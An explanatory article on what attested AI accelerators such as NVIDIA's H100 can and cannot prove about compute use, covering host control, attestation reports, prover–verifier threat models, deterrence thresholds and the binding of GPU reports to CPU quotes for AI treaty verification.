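# Trust between host software and attested AI accelerators in verifying compute use

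## What does an attested AI accelerator prove, and what does its host do?

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA are the most familiar kind. An accelerator sits in a server, where a central processor (CPU) and its software, together called the host, control it. Many recent accelerators can produce an attestation, which is a report of the device's identity and the firmware it has loaded, meaning the low-level software that runs the chip itself. The device signs this report with a key held in its hardware.

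Attestation is mainly a security tool for cloud customers, who want to know that a rented machine is genuine before they send it their data. AI governance researchers have also proposed using it to let an outside inspector check what a company or state does with its chips. But the inspector suspects the machine's owner, who usually controls the host, so it matters which facts come from the chip and which come from the software around it.

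### One training step, from host to chip

Programs for NVIDIA's GPUs run on a software platform called CUDA. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the CUDA documentation, an application always starts on the CPU. Host code copies data between the host's memory and the GPU's memory, starts code on the GPU and waits for it to finish. NVIDIA calls a function that the host sends to the GPU for execution a kernel. The term "GPU kernel" avoids confusion with an operating system's kernel.

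The worked example in NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* adds two lists of 1,024 numbers. The host program reserves memory on the host and the GPU, fills the lists, copies them to the GPU and launches an addition kernel as 4 blocks of 256 threads, with one addition per thread. It then waits for the GPU to finish and copies the result back. The GPU has performed 1,024 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit for counting training compute). The host determined that count by choosing the length of the lists, the number of threads and the operation to run.

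A training step for a language model has the same outline, with far more launches. A training framework on the host reads a batch of text from storage, turns it into numbers and copies them to the GPU. It then launches a long series of kernels that pass the batch through the network, measure the error, compute how each weight should change and change it. Most of this work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* FLOP, so here too the count follows from shapes that the host has set. The framework reaches the GPU through the CUDA libraries and NVIDIA's driver, which is part of the host's operating system. They place commands in memory buffers, and the GPU fetches the commands over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its attached devices. At the end of the step, the host may copy back the error and, occasionally, the weights, which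 it saves.

The host thus decides which kernels run, on what data, in what order and when. Only the host's software identifies a computation as part of a particular model, dataset or training run. A GPU multiplies the same matrices in the same way whether they belong to a weather model or to a model that a treaty forbids. Kernel launches are asynchronous, so the host program continues before the kernel has finished, and possibly before it has started. A log of launches therefore records what the host requested, and the host can confirm that the work is complete only through a later synchronisation.

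A GPU measures its own utilisation, memory traffic and power, but host software ordinarily reads these figures and passes them on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security of NVIDIA's H100, reports that in the GPU's ordinary mode an administrator on the host can freely read and modify its control and status registers and its memory. A confidential mode blocks most of this access. The study discusses registers in general and does not test the usage counters, so it does not establish that a host can falsify every figure at its source. A dishonest host hardly needs to do so, because it can read a true figure and report a different one.

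### Hashes, roots of trust and measured boot

Attestation relies on the cryptographic hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a computer can calculate from any file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment to a file's contents. For example, an operator publishes the hash of a training log today and shows the log to an inspector next year, who hashes it again and compares the results. If outsiders could guess the log's contents, the operator mixes in a random number before hashing so that they can't confirm a guess by hashing it. The commitment lets the inspector detect later changes to the log, but it doesn't show that the log was true when the operator wrote it.

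Hashes also record how a device started. A computer boots in stages, and in measured boot each stage hashes the next one before running it, then folds that hash into a protected register. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) gives the steps for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many PCs and servers. The module takes the register's current value, joins it to the hash of the new component, hashes the pair and stores the result:

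*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*( *R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *H*(*D*) )

Here *H* is the hash function, *D* is the component about to run, and ‖ means joining end to end. The final value depends on every component and their order, and software that starts late in the sequence cannot erase the record of what ran before it. Secure boot is related but stricter, because the device refuses to run software that lacks an approved signature, whereas measured boot would run it and record that it ran. The H100 checks signatures on its firmware as it starts, and it also signs measurements of that firmware for outsiders to inspect.

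The sequence has to begin with hardware that no earlier stage has checked. This hardware and its key are the root of trust, on which every later check depends. In an H100, the root of trust includes a unique Device Identity Key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture, and start-up code that nobody can change afterwards. An attacker who extracted that key could forge reports that pass every test described below.

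A measurement is meaningful only when compared with the value it should have, called a reference value or, in NVIDIA's usage, a "golden measurement". *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the internet standards community shared terms for the parties involved. NVIDIA (2024) applies these terms to its own networking products, for which it is both the endorser, which vouches for the device, and the provider of the reference values. NVIDIA has much the same roles for its GPUs, since it makes the chip, certifies its key and publishes the firmware hashes that a good chip should report.

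A match therefore means that the chip runs the firmware NVIDIA expects, but not necessarily that the firmware does what an outsider hopes. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. It gives the example of a state that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. An unexplained hash would not help, because it would match the compromised version.

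### A GPU report, field by field

The party requesting a report first chooses a nonce, a random number used only once. Host software sends the nonce through the driver to the GPU. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements in a report, signs the report and returns it by the same route. Because the GPU has no independent connection to the outside, the host can delay or withhold the report. However, unless the host obtains the signing key, it cannot alter the report without invalidating the signature.

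Gu and colleagues traced how an H100's attestation report is checked. The chip derives the attestation key that signs the report from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect this key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies two of them and the driver supplies three, including the root. Because a malicious driver could supply a false root, the checking software discards the driver's copy and uses its own. The software queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked, then verifies the report's signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of some piece of firmware or configuration, and a block that identifies the firmware and driver versions. The software uses those versions to fetch the matching reference manifests from NVIDIA, checks the manifests' signatures, and compares the measurements with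 the reference values record by record.

The outcome is a list of claims. These are the checker's findings, where the report is the raw evidence. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines them, and the ones that carry most of the weight are these:

| Claim | What a good value establishes |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain of the report | NVIDIA certified the chip that holds the signing key, and the certificates are neither expired nor revoked |
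| Firmware identity match | The firmware identity in the certificate agrees with the one in the report |
| Report signature verified | Nobody has changed the report since the chip signed it |
| Nonce match | The chip produced the report after receiving this nonce, so it is not an old report sent again |
| `hwmodel`, `ueid` | The hardware model and the unique identity of the device |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Which versions the report identifies (the VBIOS is start-up firmware stored on the card) |
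| `measres` | The measurements match the reference values for those versions |
| `secboot` | Secure boot is on |
| `dbgstat` | Debugging facilities, which could expose the chip's internals, are off |

A fresh report that passes shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running known firmware in a known security mode. This alone is useful to an inspector, because an operator would have to defeat the hardware to pass off a counterfeit chip or to load altered firmware and conceal it.

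The "driver" measurements in the table cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The reply added that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver running on the host. It was answering a user who had compiled and loaded a modified NVIDIA driver on the host and was surprised that attestation still passed. A forum thread is modest evidence, but the explanation fits Gu and colleagues' observation that NVIDIA ships this firmware bundled with its driver releases. So the program that submits the work and reads the counters can change while the report stays valid.

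The list of claims also contains no field for the kernels that ran, the data they ran on or the FLOP they used. Adding one would not be enough, because the measurements must equal values that NVIDIA fixed in advance, whatever the customer runs, and so cannot carry information about the workload. If one GPU stood idle for a month while an identical one trained a forbidden model, their reports would differ in the device identity, nonce, certificates and signature, but an inspector could not tell from the reports which GPU had done the training.

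The nonce shows that the report is recent, but the report doesn't cover the hours before or after it, so daily requests yield only a series of snapshots. The report also doesn't give a location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's mechanism establishes device identity and firmware state but does not address where the machine physically is.

The trusted computing base (TCB) for a security claim is the set of components that must behave correctly for the claim to hold, and it can be much larger for one claim than for another. For the claim "this is a genuine H100 with approved firmware", the TCB consists of the chip's security hardware and firmware, NVIDIA's certificates and manifests, and the checker's own software. It does not include the host. For the claim "this H100 spent March training the declared model", the evidence would ordinarily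 come from the host's operating system, driver, training framework and logs, so the TCB also includes these components, all of which the operator controls.

One response is to attest the host as well. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that the surrounding system software cannot read or alter, and a confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual pairing, in which a remote party checks both the CPU's signed measurement of the virtual machine and the GPU's report. Standards for combining the two are still at an early stage. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026), a draft, proposes a common format for Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. With this pairing, the signed measurement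 covers some of the host's software, but how much that helps depends on what the software does after it starts and on who wrote it.

### Provers, verifiers and declarations

The most developed account of what an inspector would need comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review. They borrow two terms from computer security. The prover operates the chips and makes claims about their use; it may be a company or a government. The verifier checks those claims, and may be a government body or a third party. (In technical documents on attestation, "verifier" often means just the software that checks a report. An inspecting body would run such software as one of its tools.)

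Baker and colleagues argue for verification partly because states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same. Restraint by one side alone could leave that side worse off. An arms control treaty might, for instance, require tests of a powerful model for weapons-related risks before its wide deployment. Verification could also benefit commerce, because reliable checks on how buyers use high-end AI chips might allow narrower export rules. The United States restricts exports of these chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless uses as well as military ones. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, but concede that some small-scale uses could also be dangerous.

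Verification in the scheme begins with a compute-use declaration, in which the prover states what its accelerators ran, on what data and for how long. The declaration would include model weights, training code and data, and details such as intermediate results and hardware utilisation. Much of this is highly valuable, so provers would submit it through technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests without seeing the secrets.

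Baker and colleagues then divide the task into two halves. One is to check that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules. This requires the declaration to be accurate, meaning that the prover did the work it describes, and the work to be permitted. The other is to check completeness, meaning that there are no undeclared uses, either on clusters the verifier knows about or on clusters hidden from it.

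Suppose a company declares that it used 10,000 GPUs for three months to train a weather model. The verifier has to check whether the chips really trained that model, whether the rules allow it, whether the same chips did something else at night, and whether the company has another 10,000 in a building it never mentioned. Doing three of these checks well does not make up for failing at the fourth, because a prover intent on cheating will choose the route least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might combine small violations of several kinds, which makes the overall chance of detection harder to calculate.

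Attestation helps with some items on this list more than others. A hidden cluster sends no reports, so signatures from the known chips cannot expose it. For the declared cluster, the reports can establish which GPUs are present and their models, and the verifier can then calculate the most arithmetic they could have done in three months. The reports do not show how much of that capacity the company used, or for what, so the verifier also needs a record of the work: the code, data hashes, launch logs and usage figures.

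The host normally supplies this record. The GPU could in principle sign the record or a hash of it, and the signature would be valid. But if the GPU only signs what the host gives it, the signature proves only that a genuine device signed the record and that the record has not changed since. A false record would get an equally valid signature. How much, then, does an accelerator's signature prove about compute use when the host supplies part of the evidence?

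## Whom must the verifier distrust?

A threat model lists who might attack a system, what the attacker controls and which components everyone trusts. The attestation features in today's accelerators were designed for a threat model in which the attacker runs the data centre and the honest party rents a machine there. In compute verification the suspect often owns the machine, its software and the building, so the attestation signature has to provide evidence about the suspect's own compute use instead of protecting a renter from the operator.

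### Customer against cloud, verifier against prover

In commercial confidential computing, a customer rents a virtual machine from a cloud company. The company controls the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. Ordinarily, the hypervisor could read everything the customer does, but a confidential virtual machine blocks that access. PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual assumptions for Intel's CPUs and NVIDIA's H100. The attacker controls the host, can alter any memory, disk or device outside the protected boundary, and carries every network message. The paper assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware can be trusted. It excludes denial of service and physical attacks, such as tapping the memory or swapping one GPU for another.

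PAL\*M itself has a different purpose. It lets a model provider prove facts about its models to a regulator or customer, so the verifier must distrust the provider. It is reasonable to leave out physical attacks if the provider rents its machines from an independent cloud, because it can't reach the hardware, but not if the provider trains models in its own building, where it can.

| | Commercial confidential computing | Compute verification |
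|---|---|---|
| Who wants the attestation | The customer | The verifier |
| Who chooses the model, code and data | The customer | The prover |
| Who controls the software inside the virtual machine | The customer | The prover |
| Who controls the hypervisor and host operating system | The cloud company, which the customer distrusts | The prover, or a cloud company that may be its ally |
| Who has physical access to the chips | The cloud company | The prover, or a cloud company that may be its ally |
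| Who made the chip and certified its key | A vendor that the customer trusts | A vendor that one side may distrust |
| What the reader of the report fears | The host will steal or alter the workload | The prover will run forbidden work or misdescribe what it ran |

Suppose an attestation shows a genuine H100 in confidential mode, attached to a virtual machine with a particular hash. The customer built that virtual machine, calculated its hash before uploading it, and wants to know whether the cloud is running it as agreed. If the two hashes match, the customer can conclude that the cloud has loaded the right software on hardware that keeps the cloud out.

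The verifier wants to know what the software did with the chip after it was loaded. Here the prover built the virtual machine, so a matching measurement shows only that the prover loaded the software it said it would. That helps only if the verifier has examined the software and knows what it can and can't do after it starts. The virtual machine's isolation can also work against the verifier, because it prevents a monitoring program in the hypervisor from detecting a developer's forbidden training run, just as it prevents the program from reading a hospital's patient records.

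The verifier's position is easier when the host belongs to someone other than the prover. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on hardware for checking how companies and states use AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that a domestic regulator could rely on cloud companies as intermediaries. The host's records would then come from the cloud company. They warn that for international agreements, there may be nobody all sides would trust with such a close view of their AI programmes.

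Researchers who assume a dishonest prover disagree about how much to let it control. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for proving how a trainer produced a model, gives the trainer control of the training script, data, memory and storage, and allows it to collude with the program that prepares the proof. This control is only at user level, but a server's owner also controls the operating system. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) begins with a verifier who can only read the power supply and check the declared number format, while the prover freely chooses the number format and input values of any hidden work. The verifier can narrow its estimate by measuring more or by assuming something about the adversary, such as the kind of workload it would want to hide, but if that assumption is wrong, the estimate will look more precise than it is.

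### From a regulated firm to a state with its own chipmakers

Provers also differ in their resources and in how much they mind being caught. A company under domestic regulation has the fewest options. Any employee who knows about the cheating might report it, so Petrie and Aarne expect an attempt to involve only a few trusted people. If inspectors examine chips at random, the company must make its tampering hard to find or confine it to a few devices that it can plausibly report as lost. It might prefer to use a firmware flaw that would look accidental if discovered, or exploit loose wording in the rules.

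In Volkswagen's emissions fraud, dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. The cars' software detected the test and changed how the engine ran until the test ended. The case suggests that fear of whistleblowers restrains a firm less than a regulator might hope, and that software controlled by the suspected firm is poor evidence even when the test itself is sound.

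A state that secretly breaks a treaty can assign to the work hundreds of specialists who keep secrets as part of their job. But it still wants other countries to believe that it is complying, so foreign intelligence, random inspections and tamper-evident packaging limit what it can safely try.

An overt adversary no longer cares about detection. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that openly abandons its commitments and assigns thousands of experts to defeat the restrictions in its chips. One exploitable flaw could then let it remove the restrictions from its entire fleet. This matters when an agreement relies on the chips to enforce future limits. Verification alone only requires that tampering leave evidence, but enforcement requires hardware that disables itself before the owner can remove the controls. Host software can't provide this by itself, because the owner can replace it.

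The hardest prover to check is a state that works with its chip suppliers. Petrie and Aarne note that a state subject to verification may help design or manufacture the verification hardware, and could introduce weaknesses that other parties would struggle to find. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that the prover is a government acting with all its domestic companies. The paper is a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

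That assumption undermines the certificate chain linking a GPU's report to NVIDIA. If the United States were the prover, a Chinese verifier would be asking a company under American jurisdiction to vouch for American conduct. If China were the prover, an American verifier might accept NVIDIA's certificate, but China would worry about what else the chip contained. With Huawei chips, the two countries' concerns would be reversed.

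Cankaya sorts the parts of a monitored data centre by how far checking can make them trustworthy. Guards and sensors continuously watch the perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch, the cables of the monitoring equipment, and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers. Inspectors take random samples of the analogue parts that split or block light signals, and establish who made each device. Two categories stay untrusted even after inspection:

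- any chip-based device that processes information, unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home;
- any software, unless the party relying on it wrote it at home or can verify it by formal proof.

This rule excludes the host CPU, the driver, the accelerator and its root of trust for at least one of two rival states. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the accelerators in use, so a strict reading would exclude them for the United States too. Signatures from such chips could still provide additional evidence, but Cankaya rules out a system that depends on them alone.

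The case for such a strict rule is that nobody knows how to prove a complex chip free of sabotage. Cankaya points to research showing that a manufacturer can compromise a chip without changing its layout, in a way nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The rule is still one researcher's judgement, based partly on conversations with security experts, and Cankaya describes the draft's threat model as under-developed. A domestic regulator that trusts NVIDIA's certificates does not need a rule this strict.

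### When does detection deter?

A verifier that had to prevent every possible violation by a state would probably fail. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) propose the less demanding goal of protecting against a covert adversary, one that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They studied cryptographic protocols in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Designers had usually assumed either that participants would follow the protocol while trying to learn extra information, or that they might do anything. Protocols built on the first assumption offer weak protection, and those built on the second were inefficient.

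A deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1 measures the protection against cheating. If an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × *p*. A designer can choose ε, but a higher value requires more work. In one protocol, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other party opens all but one to check them. A cheat who spoils a single copy escapes only if that copy is left unopened. An ε of one half takes three copies, and an ε of about nine tenths takes ten, along with extra protection for the inputs.

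Cankaya applies the idea to AI treaties and expresses it as a condition. Cheating doesn't pay if

*q* × *L* > *G*

where *q* is the probability of detection, *L* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose a forbidden training run would be worth $200 million to a company, and getting caught would cost it $1 billion in fines and lost business. The verifier then needs *q* to exceed 20%. A state might value a strategic lead at $50 billion and expect sanctions worth $60 billion, in which case *q* must exceed 83%. If the sanctions would cost only $40 billion, even certain detection wouldn't deter it.

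Random sampling can produce a high *q* even if the verifier checks few workloads. If it checks 1% of workloads, chosen after they have run, and the prover's scheme involves *n* forbidden workloads, the chance that at least one falls into the sample is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 18% for 20 workloads, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Cankaya considers a covert adversary far easier to defend against than an open one because the verifier has many chances to detect it and needs to succeed only once.

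If the host compiles the list of workloads and leaves out the forbidden ones, the verifier will never find them by sampling from that list. The formula also treats each forbidden workload as a separate chance of discovery, but Cankaya concedes that attackers can rehearse on a private replica of the monitoring system and use only methods that have proved reliable. A flaw that hides one workload may then hide three hundred. If a regime's overall chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues estimate, excellent monitoring of the chips can't compensate for a log that the prover can edit.

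Deterrence can also hold when detection is unlikely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries, with payoffs chosen for illustration. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival fails to respond, and 1.0 in an open race. If the rival detects cheating in time, an open race follows. Cheating is therefore no better than complying once the probability of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

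At that level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing its chances to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, and in the same example neither country would agree to pay for even twice as much. The verifier is therefore relying on the prover to weigh its interests as the model assumes. A government that overestimates what it would gain by cheating, or doubts that anyone will punish it, may cheat anyway.

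Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that a system is secure enough if most actors would lose more than they gain by circumventing it. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that still made covert violations less worthwhile. The convention is an awkward precedent because it has no inspection regime of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

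### Faults as an alibi

Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is true. In a real data centre, broken equipment would cause many of the alarms. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If a prover claims that a server crashed and lost part of the night's records, the crash itself would not be unusual.

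A believable excuse weakens deterrence because detection only matters if somebody acts on it. If *a* is the probability that others accept a detected anomaly as cheating, the condition for deterrence becomes *q* × *a* × *L* > *G*. The company in the earlier example stands to gain $200 million and lose $1 billion. If the verifier detects 60% of violations and others accept every detection as cheating, the expected penalty is $600 million, three times the gain. If the company can pass off three out of four detections as malfunctions, the expected penalty falls to $150 million, which is less than the gain.

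The verifier can't treat every anomaly as a violation. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose it makes one million checks daily and an innocent fault upsets one check in a million. That produces about 365 false alarms a year. If the prover also cheats and causes five real alarms that year, they make up just over 1% of the total. The verifier would wreck the agreement if it made an accusation after every alarm, but it would miss the cheating if it dismissed them all.

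Aumann and Lindell require a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning that it almost never accuses an honest party, because a cheater could otherwise blame an anomaly in the protocol. The honest parties must also agree on who cheated, or they can't punish anyone. To handle crashes, participants can save their inputs and random values to disk before they begin, and save each incoming message before replying. A machine that fails can then restart where it left off, and a crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment would look highly suspicious. An AI cluster could do the same by committing to its records as it goes and keeping copies elsewhere. But the mathematical proof that honest participants will almost never trigger an alarm doesn't carry over to a cluster, where the rate of false alarms depends on how often real hardware and software fail.

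*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that a verifier can reproduce the results of modern software for running AI models down to the last bit. This makes it harder for a prover to blame a mismatch on rounding, a common excuse because GPUs round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. The verifier must know the hardware, the software versions, the model's weights, how the operator divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. It would then need no allowance for rounding error, in which a prover could hide other work. But the prover supplies those details. As Cankaya points out, a failed reproduction may mean that the prover gave false details, that it ran a different workload or that something broke.

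In Cankaya's scheme, a prover that can't produce data matching an earlier commitment fails the check, which gives it a strong reason to keep backups. For ambiguous cases, which are harder to judge, Cankaya wants both sides to test the system in advance and learn its usual false alarms. They would also agree on an investigation that reveals more at each stage until they can attribute the anomaly to error or malice. The draft leaves the stages undecided. Baker and colleagues also list ambiguous findings and attribution among the broader challenges for verification, though they think these may be manageable.

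### A verifier with its own motives

A verifier who wanted to steal the prover's secrets could exploit investigations that reveal more at each stage. Cankaya's worst case applies to both sides, so the verifier may also be a government working with its companies to obtain model weights, code and training data. A monitor that collects enough data to identify a workload may also collect enough to copy it. Petrie and Aarne add that hidden flaws in verification hardware could let a foreign state sabotage the prover by shutting down accelerators on a signal or introducing small errors that slow the prover's research. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

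A prover with these fears will strictly limit what leaves its facility. Under Cankaya's proposal, confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The monitors send out hashes, and the prover gets a copy of every transmission so that it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the transmission contains nothing else. The monitors don't send timestamps, because the final digits could carry a hidden message, so each party records when the hashes arrive. Any closer examination happens inside the prover's facility. If it finds no problem, the only information released might be the hashes that the verifier had asked about.

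The verifier's equipment could leak one bit of information by deliberately producing a wrong result that causes a failure. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate, above which they would suspect deliberate faults. Ten faults a year could reveal the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about a rival's work. That would be far too little to steal a model, since the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

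These limits also apply to an honest verifier. A launch log detailed enough to expose a false declaration would also show how the developer trains its models, so the prover has a legitimate reason to withhold it. The prover can also refuse an investigation by claiming that the verifier caused the alarm as a pretext for looking inside. It may offer to collect the evidence with its own host software and release only a summary. That would protect its secrets, but the verifier would again depend on software that the prover controls.

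## How do today's confidential GPUs divide trust with the host?

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs in 2023 with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and continued it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). The feature protects a customer's code and data from whoever runs the server by splitting the host in two. The hypervisor and the physical machine's operating system lose access to the GPU's memory and most of its controls, while a confidential virtual machine on the same CPU keeps that access. Security documents often call only the excluded part the "host" and call the software inside the virtual machine the "guest". Both parts run on the CPU and help control the accelerator, so a verifier has to treat the guest as host software too.

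According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPUs need either an Intel CPU with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD CPU with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) to run in confidential mode. For AMD, Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP, a version that also protects memory against tampering. Some research designs secure an accelerator without a trusted execution environment on the CPU, but with NVIDIA's GPUs the CPU is the trust anchor for attestation, according to *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines.

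### From power-on to the first kernel

A GPU contains several small processors that manage it, separate from the thousands of cores that do the arithmetic. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how these processors start in an H100, mostly from driver code, patents and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, after unchangeable code in the chip has checked its firmware. On some boards, an external security chip checks it as well. NVIDIA's driver then hands over the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources and takes commands from the driver. The Foundation Security Processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on that firmware before any of it runs, so a malicious driver could withhold the firmware but couldn't substitute its own.

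The hypervisor creates the confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it, but the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Because the hypervisor chose what to load, Chantasantitam and colleagues treat the new virtual machine as untrusted until the CPU has attested it. The CPU measures the software at launch and, on request, signs the measurement in a report that Intel calls a quote.

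*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the chain of keys behind an Intel quote. An Intel program running in its own isolated area of the CPU holds the key that signs quotes. A second isolated Intel program certifies that key with another key, which Intel has certified as belonging to that machine. The quote also contains a security version number, so a verifier can reject a machine that lacks recent fixes.

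The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine opens an authenticated session with the GPU System Processor through the industry protocol SPDM. They agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 protect the copy engines, which move bulk data, and the others protect commands, fault reports and smaller transfers. A firewall on the GPU's PCIe connection blocks access from the rest of the server. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers from outside the virtual machine. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 locations do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why they must stay readable.

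The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory either, so data passes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the hypervisor can also read. To send a batch of training text, software in the guest encrypts it and places it in the buffer. A copy engine fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's memory. Results return the same way in reverse. Both ends keep a counter that advances with each message, so the check fails if an attacker resends an old message. The arithmetic cores work on unencrypted data, but once they have used the protected region, the hardware prevents them from reaching memory outside it.

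Before work starts, the user gets the GPU's report and has it checked, either inside the virtual machine or by a remote service. If the report passes, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how a customer can withhold secrets from the cloud company, such as the key that decrypts a model, until both the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements have passed. A verifier can't use this method to pressure a prover that already has the model. The prover also controls the virtual machine, so it could alter the checking software to approve anything. An outside verifier therefore needs the signed evidence itself and has to check it on its own equipment.

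### Which host software stays inside the TCB?

The following table shows which components a verifier must trust to rely on what happens inside the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Component | Inside the TCB? | Evidence about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and host operating system | No | None needed |
| Server's boot firmware, management controller and other devices | No | None needed |
| CPU hardware and its TEE firmware | Yes | CPU quote |
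| Guest's start-up firmware and kernel | Yes | CPU quote, as far as its measurements extend |
| NVIDIA driver in the guest | Yes | CPU quote, on the same condition |
| CUDA libraries, training framework and application | Yes | CPU quote, only if the guest measures them before running them |
| GPU hardware and firmware | Yes | GPU report |

In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the hypervisor, intercept traffic to the GPU, try to install altered GPU firmware and move GPUs between virtual machines. But the model includes the whole confidential virtual machine in the trusted computing base (TCB). This virtual machine holds all sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises it also defeats the GPU's protection.

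In compute verification, the prover doesn't need to compromise the virtual machine, because it wrote the software that runs there. The GPU can check that a command came from the holder of the session keys and arrived unaltered, but it has no declaration to compare the command with.

A CPU's launch measurement covers what the machine loaded at the start, but most of a training system loads later from disk. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) extends the protection by encrypting the disk. A separate key server releases the disk's key only when the measurements match those of the expected start-up sequence. This stops the machine's owner from replacing programs on a customer's disk. If the owner is also the customer, it chose the programs before encryption, so the verifier has to examine the disk's contents. Any workload certificate signed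 by guest software has the same weakness.

Confidential mode also removes some readings that a verifier might want. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai, found that NVIDIA's profiling tool disables its tracing of GPU kernels in this mode, and that the usual method of timing work on the GPU becomes unreliable. NVIDIA restricts both because precise timings could leak secrets. The guest can still log kernel launches from the CPU side. Confidential mode therefore gives a verifier the strongest evidence about which software started, but makes the verifier rely more on that software for details of what ran.

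### Binding the GPU's report to the CPU's quote

The CPU's quote identifies the software that started in a virtual machine, and the GPU's report identifies a chip, its firmware and its security mode. Neither shows that the virtual machine controls the GPU.

Suppose a company runs an approved program on server A and trains a forbidden model on server B, both with genuine hardware in confidential mode. When the verifier sends a nonce, the company returns a quote from A's CPU and a report from B's GPU, each correctly signed and containing the nonce. The verifier would wrongly conclude that the approved program controls B's GPU, when the matching nonces prove only that both machines received the same number.

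AMD and Intel CPUs can both tie the GPU's report to their own. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's report covers the launch measurement and data that the guest chooses when it requests the report. Intel's quote has a similar field for user data, and *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* uses it to embed the NVIDIA report in the quote. The field is only 64 bytes long, so only a hash of the report fits. The company then can't swap in a different GPU report without invalidating the quote.

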